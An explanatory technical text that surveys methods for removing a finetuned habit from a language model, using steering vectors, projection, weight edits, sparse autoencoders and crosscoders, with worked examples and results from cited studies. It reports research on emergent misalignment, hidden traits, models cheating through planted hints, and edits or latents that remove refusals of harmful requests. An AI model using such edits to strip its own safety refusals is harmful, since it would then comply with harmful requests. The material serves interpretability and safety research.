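Most researchers start from a difference of means. They run the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that don't, record the residual stream at one layer, average the activations within each set and subtract:

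v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

They then usually scale v to length 1. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, but v keeps any average difference between them, even one that has nothing to do with the behaviour.

One way to find a direction is to contrast prompts. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction for brevity by comparing activations at the end of prompts that ask for a very brief answer with activations at the end of prompts that invite a long one. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) instead averages activations over the model's answers to prompts that induce or suppress a trait, after a judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't fit the prompt's purpose. The company could contrast prompts that tell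 the assistant to bring up submarines with prompts that tell it to avoid them. The resulting vector would contain the topic of submarines and the difference between following the two instructions. It might also miss the habit, because finetuning may not have produced it in the way that an instruction does.

The company could instead leave out the instructions and sort the finetuned assistant's own answers by whether they mention submarines. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) similarly builds a direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, and cautions that the direction may also capture differences in the answers' content or style. The vector for the submarine habit would again contain the topic itself, since only one set of answers discusses submarines. The formal style would mostly cancel out, because the assistant writes formally in both sets.

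A third contrast, described in the previous section, compares the finetuned model with the base model on the same text. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* uses it with 6,000 coding requests, averaging within each request first so that long ones don't dominate. This comparison cancels out the topic of the text but not the formal style, so the resulting direction may mix the habit with changes the company wants to keep. Sorting the assistant's answers instead risks mixing the habit with legitimate talk of submarines. A direction that appears in both contrasts would be a better candidate than one that appears in only one of them.

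*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) includes a good control for the third contrast. The paper studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. The researchers gave a "teacher" model an instruction, such as to love cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and finetuned a "student" copy of the same model on them. The student's average activation shift became steadily more similar to the shift that the instruction had caused in the teacher. In students finetuned on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1, so training on numbers alone did not produce the similarity. The company could run this control only if it had a clean version of its training data, in which case it could simply repeat the finetuning.

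### Choosing the layer, strength and position

The residual stream changes from layer to layer, so researchers usually try a vector at several layers. When Turner and colleagues tried their weddings vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL, it had an effect even at the first layer, and the effect grew up to layer 6 and then weakened. The best layer also depends on the behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in steering the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and at layer 16 for hallucination.

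Choosing the strength takes a similar search. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, varied layer, strength and token position together. They chose the setting with the strongest effect among those where coherence was at least 90% of that of a well-behaved, unsteered model. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that the best strength differs from one vector to the next, and that finding it can take hundreds of sampled answers per vector. The company therefore can't reuse a strength that worked for another habit.

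Many methods edit the activations at every token of the prompt and the answer. Bao and colleagues argue that this interferes too much with generating the answer. They trained vectors that act on only a few prompt tokens, and these were better at making a model express a concept than vectors that act on the whole sequence. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that LoRAs have most of their effect while the model processes the prompt. But Bao and colleagues trained their vectors to add concepts, so their result is only indirect evidence about removing a habit.

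### Subtraction and projection

There are two basic ways to edit an activation h with a vector v of length 1. Subtraction removes the same amount everywhere:

h′ = h − αv

Projection removes exactly as much as the activation has along v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Suppose h = (2, 1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 3. The component of h along v is v·h = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Projection removes two units of v and gives (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has no component along v. Subtraction removes three units, one more than h had, and gives (2 − 1.8, 1 − 2.4, 0) = (0.2, −1.4, 0), whose component along v is −1, so the activation now points away from the behaviour.

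If h = (0, 0, 5), it has no component along v, so projection leaves it unchanged. Subtraction still moves it by a distance of 3, to (−1.8, −2.4, 5). Every token in unrelated text, such as a spreadsheet formula or a sum, gets the same shift, which is one source of off-target effects.

Projection can do more damage than subtraction when a user asks about submarines, although it may look safer. Suppose finetuning added a constant 3 to the component along v, and the base model's component is 0 on a recipe question and 6 on a question about how submarines dive. The third row of the table instead shows a habit with a trigger, where finetuning added nothing on recipe questions.

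| Prompt | Base model | Finetuned model | After subtracting 3 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| How submarines dive | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Recipe, habit needs a trigger | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

With a constant habit, subtraction at the right strength restores the base model's value on both prompts. Projection also restores it on the recipe prompt, but on the other prompt it removes the six units that the model used to represent the topic the user asked about. With a triggered habit, subtraction moves the value on the recipe prompt away from the base model's, while projection leaves it unchanged.

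A third operation, familiar from the replacement experiment in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, avoids both problems by returning the component to its value in the base model:

h′ = h − (v·h − v·h_base)v

If the base model's component in the first example were 0.5, this would remove 1.5 units and give (1.1, −0.2, 0). Blank and colleagues preferred this operation to projection because setting a component to zero can create activations unlike any the model normally has. But the base model has to run alongside the finetuned one, which roughly doubles the computation if the two are the same size.

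Herbster and colleagues tried a compromise that edits the activations of only some tokens. They trained a classifier to separate the activations of honest and dishonest answers, and used its boundary as a threshold. They then tested two methods that edit a token only if its component is on the wrong side of the threshold. One moves the component to a target value. The other reflects it across the threshold, so tokens furthest on the wrong side move the most.

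The researchers tested these methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B with system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. All methods recovered much of the good behaviour, but adding a fixed vector everywhere damaged general ability most and made the models repeat themselves in long conversations. A threshold would protect the company's spreadsheets in the same way, but not questions about submarines, where the component along v is probably largest.

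### How much of a finetuned trait steering removes

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), the best-known work on suppressing traits this way, computes difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. Developers can subtract a persona vector while the model runs, or add it during finetuning so that training shifts the weights less towards the trait. *Persona Vectors* recommends adding the vector during finetuning because this preserves accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

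Tang and colleagues tested subtraction on three Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 14 billion weights, before any finetuning on trait data. Subtraction reduced expression of the traits from between 4% and 34% to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except for hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell to 40% at the highest strength. Finetuning on trait data raised expression to between 89% and 100%, and the experiment doesn't show how far subtraction would have lowered those levels.

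Perin and colleagues tested persona vectors on a harder task, starting from models with strong traits that came from prompts, not from finetuning. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with traits scored from 0 to 100. The "share removed" column applies the attenuation formula to the rise in trait score that the prompt caused. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems from the first section.

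| Trait | Without prompt | With prompt | After steering | Share removed | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0 | 95.4 | 58.7 | 39% | 68.3 → 68.7 | 77.1 → 74.9 |
| Hallucination | 17.0 | 97.5 | 79.1 | 23% | 68.3 → 67.2 | 77.1 → 77.3 |
| Sycophancy | 3.6 | 92.1 | 53.7 | 43% | 68.3 → 68.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |

General ability hardly changed, but more than half of each trait remained. Steering worked better on the "evil" trait in Qwen 2.5, reducing its score from 69.9 to 12.8, so the result depends heavily on the model.

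Among studies of finetuned traits, the one by Blank and colleagues is the closest match to the company's problem. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B with rank-8 LoRAs and asked each finetuned model 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was. At a single layer, they reset the finetuned model's component along the finetuned-minus-base direction to the base model's value, which removed more than half of the trait. Adding the same direction to the base model produced the trait without finetuning. A preference for one animal is about as specific as a habit of mentioning submarines, but the study's questions were directly about the preference, whereas the submarine habit appears in answers to questions about something else.

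Broader traits have been harder to remove. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, finetuned Gemma3-4B on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces, and the model then also gave harmful answers about unrelated images. Its misalignment score rose from 1.37 to 70.71 out of 100. The best steering setting lowered it to 50.36, an attenuation of (70.71 − 50.36) / (70.71 − 1.37) = 29%. Further finetuning on harmless examples lowered it to 40.79, an attenuation of 43%. They scored the worst of three answers to each question, so an intervention that improved only some of the answers did little to lower the score.

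These attenuations are in the same range as the 36% that Nadaf achieved with projection. Herbster and colleagues report a more favourable case, in which an honesty direction taken from the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B restored honesty in a version with emergent misalignment. Steering against a finetuned trait clearly weakens it, but often leaves much of it in place. Editing only one layer may be part of the reason, since Gröger and colleagues achieved 67% on traits when they intervened in every layer.

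### A small part of the vector can cause erratic effects

Steering vectors sometimes push a model the wrong way. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the curvature of the model's response. They chose a first word that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined a loss that is low when the steered model gives this word a high probability. They then measured how the loss changes with the steering vector.

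For a small step of length s along some direction, the change in loss is approximately the slope times s, plus ½λs², where λ is the curvature in that direction. The researchers estimated the directions with the largest curvature, which they call sharp. Along these directions, the later layers turn a tiny change in the vector into a large change in the output, and the effect varies a lot between inputs. The sharpest direction had 50 to 3,727 times the curvature of the flattest one they found.

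Azizi and colleagues took ordinary difference-of-means vectors and removed the part that lay along the 15 sharpest directions. This part made up only 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length, so the vector barely changed. Even at 5%, the cosine between the original and cleaned vectors is √0.95, or about 0.975. But the cleaned vectors did better in all 25 comparisons on longer generated text. One original vector was meant to make Qwen2.5-7B refuse more harmful requests, but it lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer. The cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%.

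The researchers also steered with the sharp part alone, in 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. In each combination, the steered model gave the unwanted first word a higher probability than the wanted one on 53% to 100% of inputs. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the measure does not subtract the unsteered model's preference, and random vectors scored between 60% and 86% in most combinations. The improvement in generated text is stronger evidence.

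Cleaning a vector takes little compute, as estimating the sharp directions took about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics processor. But the company would need a different loss, because the first word of an answer is a poor guide to whether submarines will come up in the third paragraph. Removing too many directions also weakens the vector. For sycophancy in a Llama model, removing five directions worked best, and removing 25 gave worse results. Azizi and colleagues worked with ordinary instruction-tuned models, so it is unclear whether cleaning helps to remove a habit that finetuning added.

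### A direction trained for effect may not be the cause

Instead of averaging activations, the company could train a vector so that subtracting it makes submarine mentions as rare as possible. This would probably increase the attenuation, but it would not show that the company had found what finetuning changed.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies a closely related problem in activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs, copy part of an internal state from one run into the other, and measure how far the output moves. Some methods learn which part of the state to copy. Copying the learned part often moves the output further than copying the whole state, even though the whole state contains that part.

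The explanation is simple for small changes. Let Δ be the difference between the two states and w the gradient of the output, so that copying the whole state has an effect of about w·Δ. If Δ splits into two perpendicular parts, Δ₁ and Δ₂, their effects add up:

w·Δ = w·Δ₁ + w·Δ₂

If the whole direction has an effect of 1 and the learned part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. The learned part looks powerful because it leaves out everything that has the opposite effect, which it can do without isolating the concept more cleanly.

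Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to make the new answer as likely as possible in a small Qwen model judging film reviews. It had 3.0 times the effect of replacing the whole input. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they trained the direction to match the true effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. Inside the network, training for the new answer also produced directions that had an effect at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Much of the apparent evidence about the model therefore came from the training objective.

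By analogy, a vector trained to suppress mentions of submarines could be any direction that makes the word "submarine" less likely, including one that finetuning did not change. Wang and colleagues' experiments showed that there can be many such directions. *Beyond Owls* (2026) adds that a trained vector can match a finetuned model on familiar inputs but still poorly reproduce what the model learned. On a numerical task, one vector did about as well as the finetuned model on whole numbers like those in the training data, but much worse on values between them.

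Tanyel and Ayvaz class the difference of means with the methods that ignore the effect on the output, so nothing in the method favours vectors with exaggerated effects. Choosing the layer and strength that give the highest attenuation could bring back some of that bias. The company could check a vector by replacing the whole activation at the chosen layer with the base model's. If subtracting the vector reduces submarine mentions more than this replacement does, part of the vector's effect probably doesn't come from undoing the finetuning.

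### Building the projection into the weights

Steering normally requires extra code that runs with the model. Projection can avoid this, because developers can build it into the weights. If a matrix W writes Wz to the residual stream, projecting v out of its output gives

Wz − v(v·Wz) = (I − vvᵀ)Wz

where I is the identity matrix and vvᵀ is the matrix that extracts the component along v. Replacing W with W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W therefore has the same effect as projecting its output every time. Each column of W goes through the calculation from the worked example, so a column (2, 1, 0) becomes (0.8, −0.6, 0). To keep v out of the residual stream altogether, developers have to edit every matrix that writes to it. They can also multiply vvᵀ by a factor between 0 and 1 to weaken a behaviour without removing it. Subtracting a constant αv doesn't fit into a weight matrix in this way, since it doesn't depend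 on z.

Glass and colleagues tested whether such edits survive ordinary finetuning. They used five models with 3 to 14 billion weights and made one edit that suppressed refusals of harmful requests and another that increased brevity. Then they finetuned all the weights, either on example conversations or with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table shows the averages.

| | Original | After the edit | After finetuning on examples | After RLHF |
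|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Answer length in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Finetuning on examples undid an average of 69% of the refusal edit's effect, while RLHF undid 2%. The two used different data, so this doesn't show that RLHF generally undoes less of the edit. Only about 0.1% of the example conversations contained refusals, yet refusals returned in all five models, and completely in SOLAR-10.7B. The same finetuning raised the refusal rate of unedited models only from 90% to 94%, so it was not simply making every model refuse much more.

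Finetuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, even where the behaviour came back. It changed the weights along v about 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but these changes barely resembled the pattern that the edit had removed (average cosine 0.071). The models must have produced refusals in another way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. They suspect that projecting out the same direction again would no longer work, but they did not test this.

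If the company later finetunes the assistant on new support transcripts and a few of them mention submarines out of place, the habit could return even though the edit is still in the weights. The company would therefore need to measure the submarine rate again, not just check that the edit is still there, and perhaps compute a new vector.

Learned behaviours can also return after developers have trained them away. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, then retrained them on correct answers. In GPT-OSS-20B, the hint turned 70.3% of otherwise correct answers into the planted wrong one before retraining, and 5.9% afterwards. But such retraining often suppressed a behaviour only superficially, and further finetuning easily brought it back. Reinforcement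 learning gave more durable results in most settings. The researchers started some answers partway through a bad one and rewarded the model for recovering. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, retraining on correct answers held up better against further finetuning on a large amount of the original cheating data.

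## Turning down sparse autoencoder and crosscoder features

A difference of means between the company's finetuned assistant and the base model mixes the submarine habit with the formal style and the product facts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to represent each of these separately, so that the company could turn one down without changing the others.

### How an SAE splits an activation

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations, usually from a single layer. It encodes an activation h as a long list of numbers z, one for each latent:

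z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE then decodes the list by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation zᵢ:

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of the zᵢ. The penalty pushes most zᵢ to zero, so the SAE has to rebuild each activation from a few latents. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values. For example, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for GPT-4o that has 2.1 million latents and keeps 64 at each token (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*).

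The dictionary has far more latents than the residual stream has dimensions because, according to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. SAE training uses no concept labels, so researchers work out what a latent represents afterwards, mostly from the texts that activate it most strongly.

The overlap between directions is why an SAE might separate a topic from its neighbours better than a single vector can. Suppose one latent stands for submarines, with direction d₁ = (1, 0, 0), and another for ships in general, with direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). An activation contains three units of the first, five of the second and a small remainder e = (0, 0, 0.5) that the SAE can't explain:

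h = 3d₁ + 5d₂ + e = (6, 4, 0.5)

The component of h along d₁ is 6, because the ship direction partly points the same way. Projecting out d₁ would remove all six units, including the three that come from the ship latent. Setting the submarine latent to zero removes only the other three and leaves the ship latent's contribution intact. This assumes the encoder finds the right amount of each latent, which real encoders do only approximately.

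The same decomposition shows what a difference of means contains. If Δᵢ is the change in the average activation of latent i between the base and finetuned models, then

(mean of h after finetuning) − (mean of h before) = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + (change in the mean remainder)

Subtracting the difference of means removes the whole sum. With an SAE, the company can pick individual terms to turn down, provided that one or a few of them correspond to the habit.

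### Subtracting, zeroing and clamping

Researchers mainly turn a latent down by subtracting a fixed amount α of its direction dᵢ everywhere, setting its activation to zero, or clamping that activation to a chosen value c. The table shows how much of dᵢ each operation adds or removes, with α = 3 and c = 2.

| Operation | New activation | Latent at 0 | Latent at 2 | Latent at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
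| Subtract | h − αdᵢ | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Set to zero | h − zᵢdᵢ | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| Clamp | h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ | +2 | 0 | −6 |

As in the previous section, subtraction also shifts unrelated text, while setting the latent to zero removes the most when a user has actually asked about submarines. The same clamp can suppress a latent in some contexts and amplify it in others, as Duan (2026) points out in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. The company could avoid the amplification with a cap, which lowers the latent only where it exceeds c. A cap near the latent's usual level on real submarine questions would leave those answers mostly unchanged, but it would help only if the habit pushed the latent above that level.

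Some methods also discard the remainder e, or reconstruction error, at every token, because they change z and then replace the whole activation with the decoded version. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2026) does this. In the example above, zeroing the submarine latent this way would give (3, 4, 0) instead of (3, 4, 0.5).

In real models the loss is larger. The dictionaries in *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), which were trained on two models at once, explain between 72% and 80% of the variance in the activations. Even at 80%, the typical error is √0.20, or about 45%, of the typical distance between an activation and the mean. Discarding this error can damage the output even when no latent is turned down. The comparisons in Joshi and colleagues' study don't measure this damage, because their unsteered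 baseline also passes through the SAE. Adding or subtracting only the change, as in the table, keeps the error in the activation.

### Finding latents that finetuning strengthened

With millions of latents, researchers need a way to find the few that matter. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI developed one for versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after finetuning on bad advice or insecure code. They trained their SAE on a version of GPT-4o from before its chat training, using the middle layer, and then applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful finetuning. The search had four steps:

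1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and average each latent's activation over all tokens.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each of these latents' directions to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength, and have another language model grade the answers.
4. For the latents with the strongest effects, adjust the strength so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the best ten.

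Subtracting these ten directions from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. The most powerful latent fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several of the others fire on sarcasm.

The steering test was essential because the size of a latent's rise was a poor guide to its effect. The toxic persona latent had only the tenth-largest rise, and the other nine latents in the final ten ranked between 31st and 573rd. In the company's assistant, the latents with the largest rises might well represent the formal style, which appears in every answer.

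The ten latents also had different effects. Adding the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while adding a latent for satire produced factual errors. No single latent reproduced any finetuned model's mix of misbehaviour. Turning down one latent may therefore leave part of a finetuned behaviour in place.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the misalignment by further finetuning. Training the insecure-code model for 35 steps on secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. By the end of the longer retraining runs, however, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on an unrelated subject apparently removed the broad misalignment more thoroughly than the insecure coding that caused it.

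### Finding latents that contributed to an answer

Ranking latents by their rise can miss some that matter, and it requires a second model for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. They ask what would happen to the answer's probability if the activation's component along a latent's direction returned to its average level. Testing this directly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million latents, so they approximate it from a slope:

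δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ) × ((h − h̄)·dᵢ)

In this formula, h is the activation at one token of the prompt and h̄ is the average activation over many prompts. The vector g is the gradient of the answer's loss, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. A latent scores highly only if its direction both makes the answer more probable and is unusually active on the prompt.

For example, suppose the activation on a recipe question is three units above average along a latent's direction. For an answer that mentions submarines, the slope g·dᵢ is −0.2, so δᵢ = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. For another answer to the same question that doesn't mention them, the slope is +0.1, so δᵢ = −0.3. The difference, 0.9, is the latent's score for this pair of answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these scores over all tokens of the prompt and over many pairs. The approximation is accurate only if the slope stays about the same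 between the current activation and the average.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on a model finetuned to give wrong health information, using 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. For each model, they steered with the 100 latents that scored highest on attribution and with the 100 whose activation had risen most. More of the latents chosen by attribution could increase or reduce the behaviour than of those chosen by activation, and their average effect was larger. They expect ranking by activation to do even worse after broader finetuning, in which a model learns more varied behaviours. This applies directly to the company's assistant, which learned three things at once.

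The method would also be easy for the company to use. Its assistant mentions submarines in 80% of everyday answers, so a few samples for the same question should include one answer with submarines and one without. Because the method scores latents only on the prompt, it picks out those that led the model to mention submarines, rather than those that fire only because the answer is already discussing submarines.

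The two case studies had the same top latent, which fires on provocative and emotionally charged political writing. It was also the strongest at producing either behaviour, adding 53 percentage points to misalignment and 40 to undue endorsement of users' beliefs. One latent can thus control behaviours that seem unrelated, so turning it down to fix one is likely to change the other too.

### How far the behaviour falls

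Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed suppression results in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They finetuned four models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. For comparison, they finetuned the same models on good advice in the same fields. Comparing the two finetuned versions, rather than comparing the harmful one with the base model, should cancel out changes that come from the subject matter alone, but it requires clean training data.

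Most of the 200 latents that rose most in each field had nothing to do with alignment. Many represented conversation structure or particular tokens. The researchers therefore read the latents' descriptions and chose 25 to 39 candidates per model. Of these, 20% could make a well-behaved model misaligned. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same strengthened groups. The chosen latents produced average misalignment rates of 2.22% to 4.63%, compared with 0.06% to 0.20% for the random ones. Reading the descriptions clearly helped find latents that produce misalignment, but this comparison didn't test whether it helps find latents that remove it.

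To suppress misalignment, Vetter and colleagues either turned down latents that could produce it or turned up latents that the harmful finetuning had weakened. The table shows the lowest misalignment rates they report for the medical models. Attenuation is relative to the models finetuned on good medical advice, which gave misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time. They report two starting rates for Qwen, so Qwen's attenuation is a range.

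| Model | Before steering | One latent turned down | Attenuation | One latent turned up | Attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.92% | 2.92% | 89% | 1.67% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.74% or 25.42% | 3.75% | 82–85% | 2.50% | 88–90% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.50% | 0.42% | 98% | 1.25% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.00% | 4.17% | 88% | – | – |

These attenuations are far higher than the 29% and 36% that Gulati and Raval and Nadaf achieved against finetuned misalignment with single vectors or a small subspace. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured attenuation. They chose the best of several latents and strengths on the same eight questions they used to report results, with 30 answers to each, and did not check the chosen settings on new questions. They also counted an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100, so moving an answer from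 25 to 35 removed it from the count. They did not try a difference of means on the same models, so the figures don't show that SAE latents work better.

The best Llama result came from turning a latent up, which cut misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67%. That latent fires when a model describes itself as an assistant, and the harmful finetuning had weakened it. Turning it up may counterbalance the misalignment without removing its cause. Turning a latent down did about equally well, leaving 2.92% of answers misaligned, or seven out of 240 compared with four. A submarine habit may have no equivalent latent to turn up, unless finetuning also weakened something like a latent for staying on the subject.

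Suppression was less reliable in the models finetuned on harmful security advice. In Llama, turning down the same latent as in the medical model lowered misalignment from 27.08% to 8.33% but raised the share of incoherent answers from 17.92% to 22.92%. In Qwen, misalignment fell from 26.67% to 11.67% at best. Vetter and colleagues measured only misalignment and incoherence after steering, so it is unknown whether the models kept their general abilities or anything else they had learned from finetuning.

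A latent's ability to produce misalignment did not reliably predict whether turning it down would reduce misalignment. Turning down Qwen's strongest producer, a latent for the view that the end justifies the means, lowered the medical model's misalignment rate to 4.17% but the legal model's only from 21.25% to 17.92%. In Gemma 3, a latent for science-fiction scenarios about AI was the weakest producer of the nine that worked, yet turning it down suppressed misalignment best in the medical and legal models. But Llama's strongest producer was also its best suppressor in all three fields, and Gemma 2's best suppressor, a latent for megalomaniacal declarations, produced misalignment about as well as any other latent in that model.

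Vetter and colleagues suggest that turning down a latent works best when the latent matches the mechanism that finetuning used. Adding a latent's direction can produce a behaviour through a different mechanism, in which case subtracting that direction has little effect. The company should therefore choose latents by testing what happens when they are subtracted from the finetuned assistant, rather than by whether adding them to the base model makes it talk about submarines constantly.

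### What an SAE from the base model can miss

All these SAEs were trained on models without the relevant finetuning. If finetuning mainly strengthens existing concepts, as Nadaf's persona experiments suggest, the dictionary should already contain suitable latents. If it adds a new direction, no latent will match it, and the SAE will either spread the change over several loosely related latents or leave it in the reconstruction error, where turning down latents won't affect it. A submarine habit could involve both an existing latent for submarines and a new direction that makes the model mention them where they don't belong.

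*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) gives some evidence of this problem. Prasanth K finetuned Gemma-2-9B with LoRA on 10,000 general instructions, subtracted the base model's activations from the finetuned model's, and passed the differences through existing SAEs trained on the base model. The reconstruction errors were 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as the differences, so returning zero would have been more accurate. New SAEs trained on such differences had errors only 0.34 to 0.65 times as long as the differences when tested on fresh examples.

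However, a base model's SAE is trained to reconstruct whole activations, and a difference between two activations is unlike its training data. The SAE could fail on the difference even if finetuning had only strengthened concepts it already represents. A fairer test would be to encode the base and finetuned activations separately and compare the latents. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and found useful latents, though they note that longer or broader finetuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

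### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. It reads the base model's activation and the finetuned model's activation at the same token, and combines them into a single list of latents:

u = ½(E_base h_base + E_ft h_ft)

z = u with only its largest entries kept

ĥ_base = D_base z and ĥ_ft = D_ft z

Each latent has one activation but two directions, one in D_base for the base model and one in D_ft for the finetuned model. The finetuned model's share of their combined length shows how specific the latent is to that model. A share of ½ means the two directions are equally long and the latent is common to both models, while a share close to 1 means the latent exists almost only in the finetuned model.

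Kassem and colleagues explain that standard crosscoders often miss what a narrow finetuning run has added. Only a limited number of latents can be active at once, and training favours those that reduce the reconstruction error most. Features such as grammar and sentence structure appear everywhere, while a finetuned behaviour may change the activations only slightly. The crosscoder therefore uses its active latents for the common features, even if the small change has a large effect on the model's answers.

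Their remedy, Delta-Crosscoder, adds a term to the training loss that rewards the crosscoder for explaining the difference between the models:

L = L_recon + λ_s · sparsity(z) + λ_Δ · L_Δ

L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − (D_ft − D_base)z*‖²

L_recon is the ordinary reconstruction error for both models. The researchers designate 20% of the dictionary as shared latents and the other 80% as non-shared. z* is the list z with all shared latents set to zero. Shared latents still help reconstruct the activations, and more of them may be active at once, but only non-shared latents can account for the difference. The weight λ_Δ is 0.005 because larger values made the reconstruction worse.

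The training texts also emphasise the difference between the base and finetuned models. For 200,000 general prompts, the researchers had one of the two models write an answer, then ran both models on that text. Answers from the finetuned model are more likely to contain traces of what it learned. By default, the researchers also included the finetuning data, but in two settings where they left it out, the crosscoder found much the same latents.

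Kassem and colleagues trained Delta-Crosscoders on ten test models: six with emergent misalignment, two with false facts, one that hides a secret word and one with a preference for cats. For each model, they examined the three non-shared latents whose directions differed most in length. They counted a method as successful on a model if steering with a latent changed the relevant behaviour and the latent's top examples matched the finetuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the next-best method, an earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents, succeeded on six. A standard crosscoder with about 200 active latents succeeded on five according to the study's list of results but on four according to its discussion. With 400 active latents, it succeeded on four.

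The researchers also ran a null test with two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared latents had shares within 0.01 of ½, and none changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, so the method does not produce false differences between identical models. The company's case is harder because most of the differences between its two models are real but wanted. A test closer to that case would compare two finetuned models that both learned the style and product facts, but only one of which learned the habit.

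### Finding a latent is easier than removing the behaviour

Success on ten out of ten models means finding latents, not eliminating behaviours. One latent is close to what the company is looking for. When the researchers added its direction to the model finetuned on false facts about cakes, the model started discussing oven temperatures in answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting the direction gave answers much like the unsteered ones, but the unsteered model wasn't bringing up baking in these answers, so there was little to remove.

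The model with a preference for cats is a better test. With the latent turned down, it no longer mentioned cats when asked for its favourite animal and said it had none. The effects on unrelated prompts were weak and inconsistent. For emergent misalignment, adding the main latent to the base model made it strongly misaligned, while subtracting the latent from the finetuned model reduced misalignment to a lesser degree. Kassem and colleagues suspect that subtraction has a weaker effect because this latent mainly amplifies harmful answers.

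In one case, subtracting a latent raised a topic instead of suppressing it. The second model with false facts had learned that Kansas voters approved a ban on abortion, which they had in fact rejected. In the version of the experiment without finetuning data, steering this model with its main latent produced claims that the ban had been approved, whether the researchers added or subtracted the latent. The company can't assume that a latent which raises a topic when added will suppress it when subtracted.

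Turning down the wrong latent can also be dangerous. The crosscoders for emergent misalignment also had a second latent that controlled refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Finetuning had changed this latent too, so it stood out in the comparison, and developers who turned down every non-shared latent would have weakened the models' refusals.

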